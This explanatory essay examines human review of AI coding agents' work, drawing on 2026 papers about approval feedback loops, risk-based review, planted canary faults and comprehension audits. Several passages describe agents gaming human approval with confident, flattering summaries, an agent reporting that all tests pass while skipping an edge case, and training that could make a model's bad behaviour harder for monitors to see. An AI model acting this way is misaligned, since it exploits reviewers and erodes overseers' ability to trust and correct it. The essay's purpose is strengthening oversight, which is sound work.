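People's approvals can also influence how later models behave. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this could create a feedback loop. Developers train models on human approval, and they often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. A person who is tired or has lost touch with the work may approve a plan because the explanation reads well, when an alert person would have examined the plan and might have refused it. If the developer counts every approval as a success, training will favour whatever people approve easily, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. Such output gives people less reason to think, so their judgement gets worse and their next approvals are even less informative.

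The voucher change shows how this might work. One version of a coding agent stops to ask what should happen when a voucher is worth more than the order. Another reports that vouchers now work and all the tests pass. A reviewer with enough time would welcome the question, but one with 200 pull requests waiting may find it a nuisance and prefer the second version. If the developer trains on the busy reviewer's choices, later agents will ask fewer questions. Reviewers will then have fewer reminders to think about unusual orders.

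This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval in place of properly checked work. The person giving feedback can then become, in the paper's words, "the exploitable part of the reward channel".

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and their evidence covers its parts separately. They cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them, and other research in which people gave good ratings to conversations that left them less in touch with reality. They also cite experienced developers who treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. To demonstrate the whole loop, researchers would have to show that people's judgement had declined, that training on their approvals had changed the model, and that the changed model had further worsened their judgement.

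Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects on people are modest and temporary, since users learned how far to trust search engines and will learn the same about agents. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. This second argument is stronger, because a reviewer's sense of where one model goes wrong may not apply to the next. Their evidence of lasting harm is weaker. It includes users' own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, neither of which shows that experienced auditors are losing their ability to find faults.

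Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem by showing people what an agent did and why. The authors partly agree, and they propose some tools of this kind themselves. But they point out that people need judgement to use an explanation, and that explanations can be wrong or make people trust a system too much. The CriticGPT experiment supports both sides, since people did better with the tool than alone but added little that it had missed. Such tools can improve the work people approve without making those people better at judging it.

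The most ambitious objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are aligned, meaning that they have the goals their developers intend. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, while safety plans and regulations require oversight now. Training on people's preferences also can't achieve alignment alone if people prefer fluent, agreeable answers that make them less sceptical.

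They also note that developers increasingly use feedback from AI systems instead of people, which they think makes human feedback a less dependable corrective. But training on AI feedback or automated tests also weakens their loop, because a tired reviewer's approval can't distort training that doesn't use it. With both kinds of training, the larger risk is probably the yardstick problem, since people still have to decide whether the AI judges and the tests reward the right things.

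Developers can also keep the results of oversight out of training. In February, Anthropic said it had avoided directly training Claude Opus 4.6 to look good to its automated monitoring or code review. thezvi argues that some pressure remains if a company uses its monitors' findings when deciding how to train the next model, because it will tend to keep whatever changes make the warnings stop. The warnings might stop because the model behaves better or because its bad behaviour has become harder to see.

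Mitchell and colleagues accept that training on people's preferences can be part of oversight, provided developers check approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality. At the voucher shop, that could mean revisiting old approvals when a fault comes to light. Once customers start turning vouchers into cash, the pull request should count as a mistake by both the agent that wrote it and the reviewer who approved it, and nobody should use it as an example of good work.

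## What could keep human review effective?

Revisiting old approvals shows a team which reviews failed, but only after the faulty code has caused losses. Researchers and companies have proposed many ways to improve the review itself, though few have been properly tested. Some aim to protect reviewers' attention, some to help people understand changes they didn't write, and some to maintain the skill of finding faults.

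### Fewer and smaller changes

If pull requests arrive faster than people can review them, the queue keeps growing, and many changes go out of date before anyone can merge them. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI project with more than 2,500 open pull requests. Another project, Pi, limits submissions by automatically closing pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust and sometimes pausing all outside contributions. The project loses some good work from strangers as a result, and Ronacher gives no figures on whether these limits improve review.

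A company can limit its own agents in the same way. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes caps on how many changes Meta's coding agent can merge each day without human review. Each "runbook", a stored set of instructions for one kind of change, has its own cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes. A runbook qualifies only if it has gone 60 days without causing an incident and people have rejected few of its changes.

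Teams can also ask for smaller changes. In the test by Yang and colleagues, AI reviewers that would find a bug 70 per cent of the time in a typical change would find it about 58 per cent of the time in a change one standard deviation larger. Mixing code, tests and configuration in one change also made bugs harder to find. Human reviewers show a similar pattern with changes that touch many files. But large changes are often difficult for other reasons, so these comparisons don't prove that splitting a change would help. Splitting can also hide a fault that is visible only when someone reads two parts together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the reviewer all of it. Teams could limit each pull request to one purpose, however many lines that takes, which would avoid needlessly large changes without separating parts that need to be read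 together.

### Spending hours where harm is likely

Meta's RADAR system automatically approves low-risk changes and sends the rest to people. An AI-written change has to pass fixed rules, then a model that predicts the risk of an incident, then an AI reviewer whose confidence that the change is safe must be at least 8 out of 10. Approved changes wait before merging so that a person can still object. RADAR has examined more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. The changes it reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often.

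These ratios don't show that skipping human review was safe, because Meta chose changes that already looked safe to go without it. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10 per cent of changes, including 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. Flagged changes would then be about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as unflagged ones, regardless of who reviewed them.

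The same example can show what a small team might gain. Suppose the voucher shop has 40 reviewer hours a week for 240 pull requests, ten of which contain a serious fault. The likely harm of a change is the chance of a fault multiplied by what the fault would cost, so a 2 per cent chance of losing 100,000 through the payment module outranks a 20 per cent chance of losing 500 through the newsletter. To keep the arithmetic short, assume all ten faults would cost the same and the 24 riskiest changes contain six of them. Assume also that a reviewer finds 20 per cent of faults in a ten-minute review and 60 per cent in a 75-minute review.

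| | Ten minutes for every change | Hours allocated by likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 24 changes (6 faults) | 4 hours, 1.2 faults found | 30 hours, 3.6 faults found |
| Other 216 changes (4 faults) | 36 hours, 0.8 faults found | 10 hours on a random 60, 0.2 faults found |
| Total | 2.0 faults found | 3.8 faults found |

Allocating review effort by likely harm nearly doubles the number of faults found, but only if the risk scores are good. If the scores were no better than chance, reviewers would find 1.1 faults, compared with 2 if they split their effort evenly. Allocating by likely harm beats the even split only if the tenth of changes scored as riskiest contains at least 27 per cent of the faults.

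The voucher change could easily be among the 156 that nobody opens. The random sample of 60 finds few faults in any one week, but over several months the shop would learn from it what kinds of fault its scores miss. A rule based on what a change affects could also help. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose closer review whenever a change affects permissions or an interface that other parts of the system depend on. The amount due goes straight to the payment module, so the voucher change would qualify if somebody noticed the connection.

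### Pauses, rotation and signs of fatigue

A reviewer who has 75 minutes to review a change may still approve it after five minutes. Mitchell and colleagues propose interrupting the routine at important moments with a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" They also recommend compulsory breaks, shifts for long tasks, and rotation between tasks or between work with and without AI. Managers should stop setting targets that reward volume, and nobody should oversee work they would benefit from approving.

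A team could look for several signs that a reviewer's attention is slipping. The reviewer may spend less time on each review while approving at the same rate, disagree with the agent less often, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. None of these signs is conclusive, since better code would also lead to quicker approvals. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever it measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave the page open without reading it.

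Rotation can weaken code review by moving people away from the systems they know. A fresh reviewer who has never seen the payment module may be worse than a tired one who knows it well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) also warn, in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, that pausing too often to request approval leads people to approve without thinking. They suggest letting routine work through and requiring a written justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Mitchell and colleagues base their measures on research on automation and human attention, and report no trial of the whole set with people reviewing agents' work.

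In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) focus on whether the overseer's job is possible. Overseers need information that reveals a problem, the ability to notice and interpret it, and the authority, skill and time to act. The researchers recommend assigned roles, training and long-term investment in expertise, and, like Bainbridge, they warn against long periods of passive monitoring. They applied their framework on paper in four fields but did not measure whether anyone's oversight improved. The hiring example revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other, which can also happen when a pull request has two reviewers.

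### Evidence, owners and summaries

A reviewer understands a change faster if its author has to state what the change guarantees and show that those guarantees hold. Wang and colleagues built a prototype, Consensus Control, that displays each guarantee beside the relevant code and the evidence for it. The prototype ties evidence to a particular version of the code, so a test that passed on an old version doesn't count as evidence for a new one.

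In one example, the promise was that a quiz game would give exactly three hints per question. The code added missing hints but didn't remove extra ones. A reviewer who saw the promise and the code together could ask where the upper limit was enforced and test the game with two, three and four hints. The tests had not run, so the tool disabled approval. But the tool would help with the voucher change only if someone had thought to promise that no customer could turn a voucher into cash.

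In August 2026, ten experienced researchers and developers used the prototype on their own projects for three days. They said they understood agents' changes more clearly and quickly, but their reviews weren't timed. The same people then judged two test cases in each of three text formats. They got 18 of 20 answers fully correct with plain source excerpts, and all 20 with each of the other two formats, an organised list and a list that also traced dependencies. Both answers that weren't fully correct came from one participant, who had read a label differently but still rejected the faulty changes. Average scores for mental effort also hardly differed between formats.

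The study is small and preliminary, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The cases were too easy to reveal differences between the formats, and every case needed correcting, so the study couldn't test whether people would wrongly block a sound change. The longest format also contained more than twice as much material as the shortest.

Someone also has to be able to explain the change. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which resemble the oral defence of a thesis. Independent auditors choose a piece of AI research or development work, and the people responsible explain it without AI help. As a group, they need a deep understanding of its design and behaviour, but they don't have to explain inner workings of a neural network that nobody in the industry understands. If they fail, development and any release that depends on the work stop until they can explain it. After repeated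 failures, the team can lose its permission to release anything.

Auditing a sample of changes takes much less work than making people explain every one, and the prospect of an audit may make them check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues also measured a decline in review comments, which is a reason to try audits but not evidence that audits work. A named owner also needs enough time and authority to refuse a change, or they will only be blamed for problems they couldn't prevent.

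Reading a summary of an agent's work takes even less effort, but it is riskier. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that his colleagues increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Like a test, a summary may repeat the agent's mistakes if the same agent wrote the code. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking summaries against the raw record of what the agent did. They also suggest that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. At the shop, a reviewer could take a minute to list what might go wrong with a gift voucher before reading that all the tests pass.

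### Practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Half a day a week would take a tenth of a reviewer's working time. The practice should include looking for faults in unfamiliar code, since thinking skills may fade first, as they did among the pilots. The shop could combine this practice with its random sample of low-risk changes by having people review those changes before seeing any AI comments. This would also give the shop an independent check on its AI reviewer.

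Tomašev and colleagues (February 2026) go further and suggest deliberately giving people some tasks that an AI system could do more efficiently. For junior staff, the system would choose tasks just beyond their current ability and gradually withdraw its help. A junior developer at the shop might get a payment bug with a half-written test, then another bug with no test.

This proposal conflicts with risk-based review. Beginners often learn a codebase by doing the routine jobs that Meta's agent handles, such as removing unused code and writing tests. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of shared knowledge acceptable so far but say that may change as automation expands. Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested their scheme, so nobody knows how many hours of inefficient work it takes to produce a competent reviewer.

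AI could also do the teaching. *Agents That Teach* describes SHIELD, a prototype that reads a coding agent's record of its changes, reasons and rejected alternatives. When the agent uses an idea the developer may not know, SHIELD queues a question for later. In one demonstration, an agent changed how a payment system retries failed messages, and SHIELD asked the developer to explain the main idea behind the change. It then offered a short lesson and checked whether the developer had understood.

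SHIELD doesn't interrupt anyone, which also makes it easy to ignore. Accenture, which developed it, reports promising feedback from its own staff but hasn't yet run user studies. SHIELD also works from the agent's reasoning, so it can't teach people about cases the agent missed. If the agent never considered a voucher larger than the order, SHIELD would have no basis for a question about one.

### Planting known faults

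A team can both train and measure its reviewers by secretly adding known faults to the review queue. Mitchell and colleagues call these faults canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, a different task or more training. The method gives reviewers feedback that ordinary reviewing lacks. Because the faults are already known, the team can also score reviewers without relying on the auditors' own skill, which may be declining.

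Airport security uses the same technique. Software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screeners whether they spotted them. One reason to do this is that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Sabotaged code would be rarer still. But a screener looks at a bag for seconds, while a code review can take an hour, so a software team can't plant nearly as many examples.

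Suppose a reviewer reads 20 changes a day and one in a hundred contains a planted fault, which makes about 50 planted faults a year. If the reviewer catches 25 of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 37 to 63 per cent. For ten reviewers who together catch half, the range narrows to about 46 to 54 per cent. Within a year, the team could therefore detect a fall in its overall catch rate from 50 to 30 per cent, but it should be slow to judge any individual.

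The faults need careful preparation. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, planted defects in 25 of 30 pull requests and left five clean. Each defect had an automatic check, specified in advance and confirmed to detect the defect in the changed code but not in the original. Some defects broke project-specific rules, which makes them a better model for the voucher fault than simple typing errors. The same design would work with human reviewers, and the clean changes would expose anyone who scored well by objecting to everything.

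To learn what people add to automated review, a team should plant faults that its AI reviewer has already missed. It also has to keep any planted fault that reviewers approve out of the product. The measured catch rate covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

### The case for giving up line-by-line reading

Many developers think money spent on preserving people's ability to read code would do more good elsewhere. Agarwal and colleagues found practitioners arguing that AI reviewers can take over review, or that agents can check their own work as they go. A company could instead pay for better automated checks and clearer specifications.

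The economic argument for automation is strong. An hour of reading protects one change, but an automated check also protects every later change. If the shop's developers spend a day writing and enforcing a rule that no order may pay out money, the rule will catch the voucher fault and every later version of it. AI review is also cheap. At 100 dollars an hour, the shop's 40 hours of human review cost 4,000 dollars, which would buy about 1,300 reviews from the best AI reviewer in the test by Yang and colleagues. In that test, instructions that encouraged AI reviewers to explore more improved bug detection by up to 5.8 per cent and raised the cost by only a tenth.

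But the shop can write that rule only because someone knows what the payment module does with negative charges. AI reviewers did worse on company code, where more of the bugs depend on such knowledge. Ronacher also argues that machines can't be held accountable, so people have to understand software if they are to remain answerable for it. He admits that he doesn't know how to make this work if the code keeps coming faster.

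Both sides could accept that nobody should read every line of code. Where people can state exactly what they want, a formal proof may make reading the code unnecessary. The two sides disagree about whether to spend the next available hour reading code or improving the checks, and experiments could help settle this.

| Experiment | Result favouring automated checks | Result favouring human reading |
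|---|---|---|
| Send a random half of low-risk changes to human reviewers | A year later, both halves have caused similar harm and are equally easy to modify | The unread half has caused more harm or is harder to modify |
| Plant faults that have passed every automated check | People find almost none | People find a substantial share |
| Have teams repair a failure without AI | Teams that stopped reading code do as well as the others | They take much longer or make the failure worse |
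| Trace serious faults back to the original change | Most broke a rule the team could have written beforehand | Most depended on something unwritten that an informed reader would have noticed |

Meta could run the first experiment with little extra work. RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 changes in a day and approves about 60 per cent of those eligible, so if Meta sent one in a hundred approved changes to a person, it would add up to 150 human reviews a day. Serious incidents among such changes are rare, so Meta would have to run the comparison for months, and also count reverts and repairs and measure how long later changes take.
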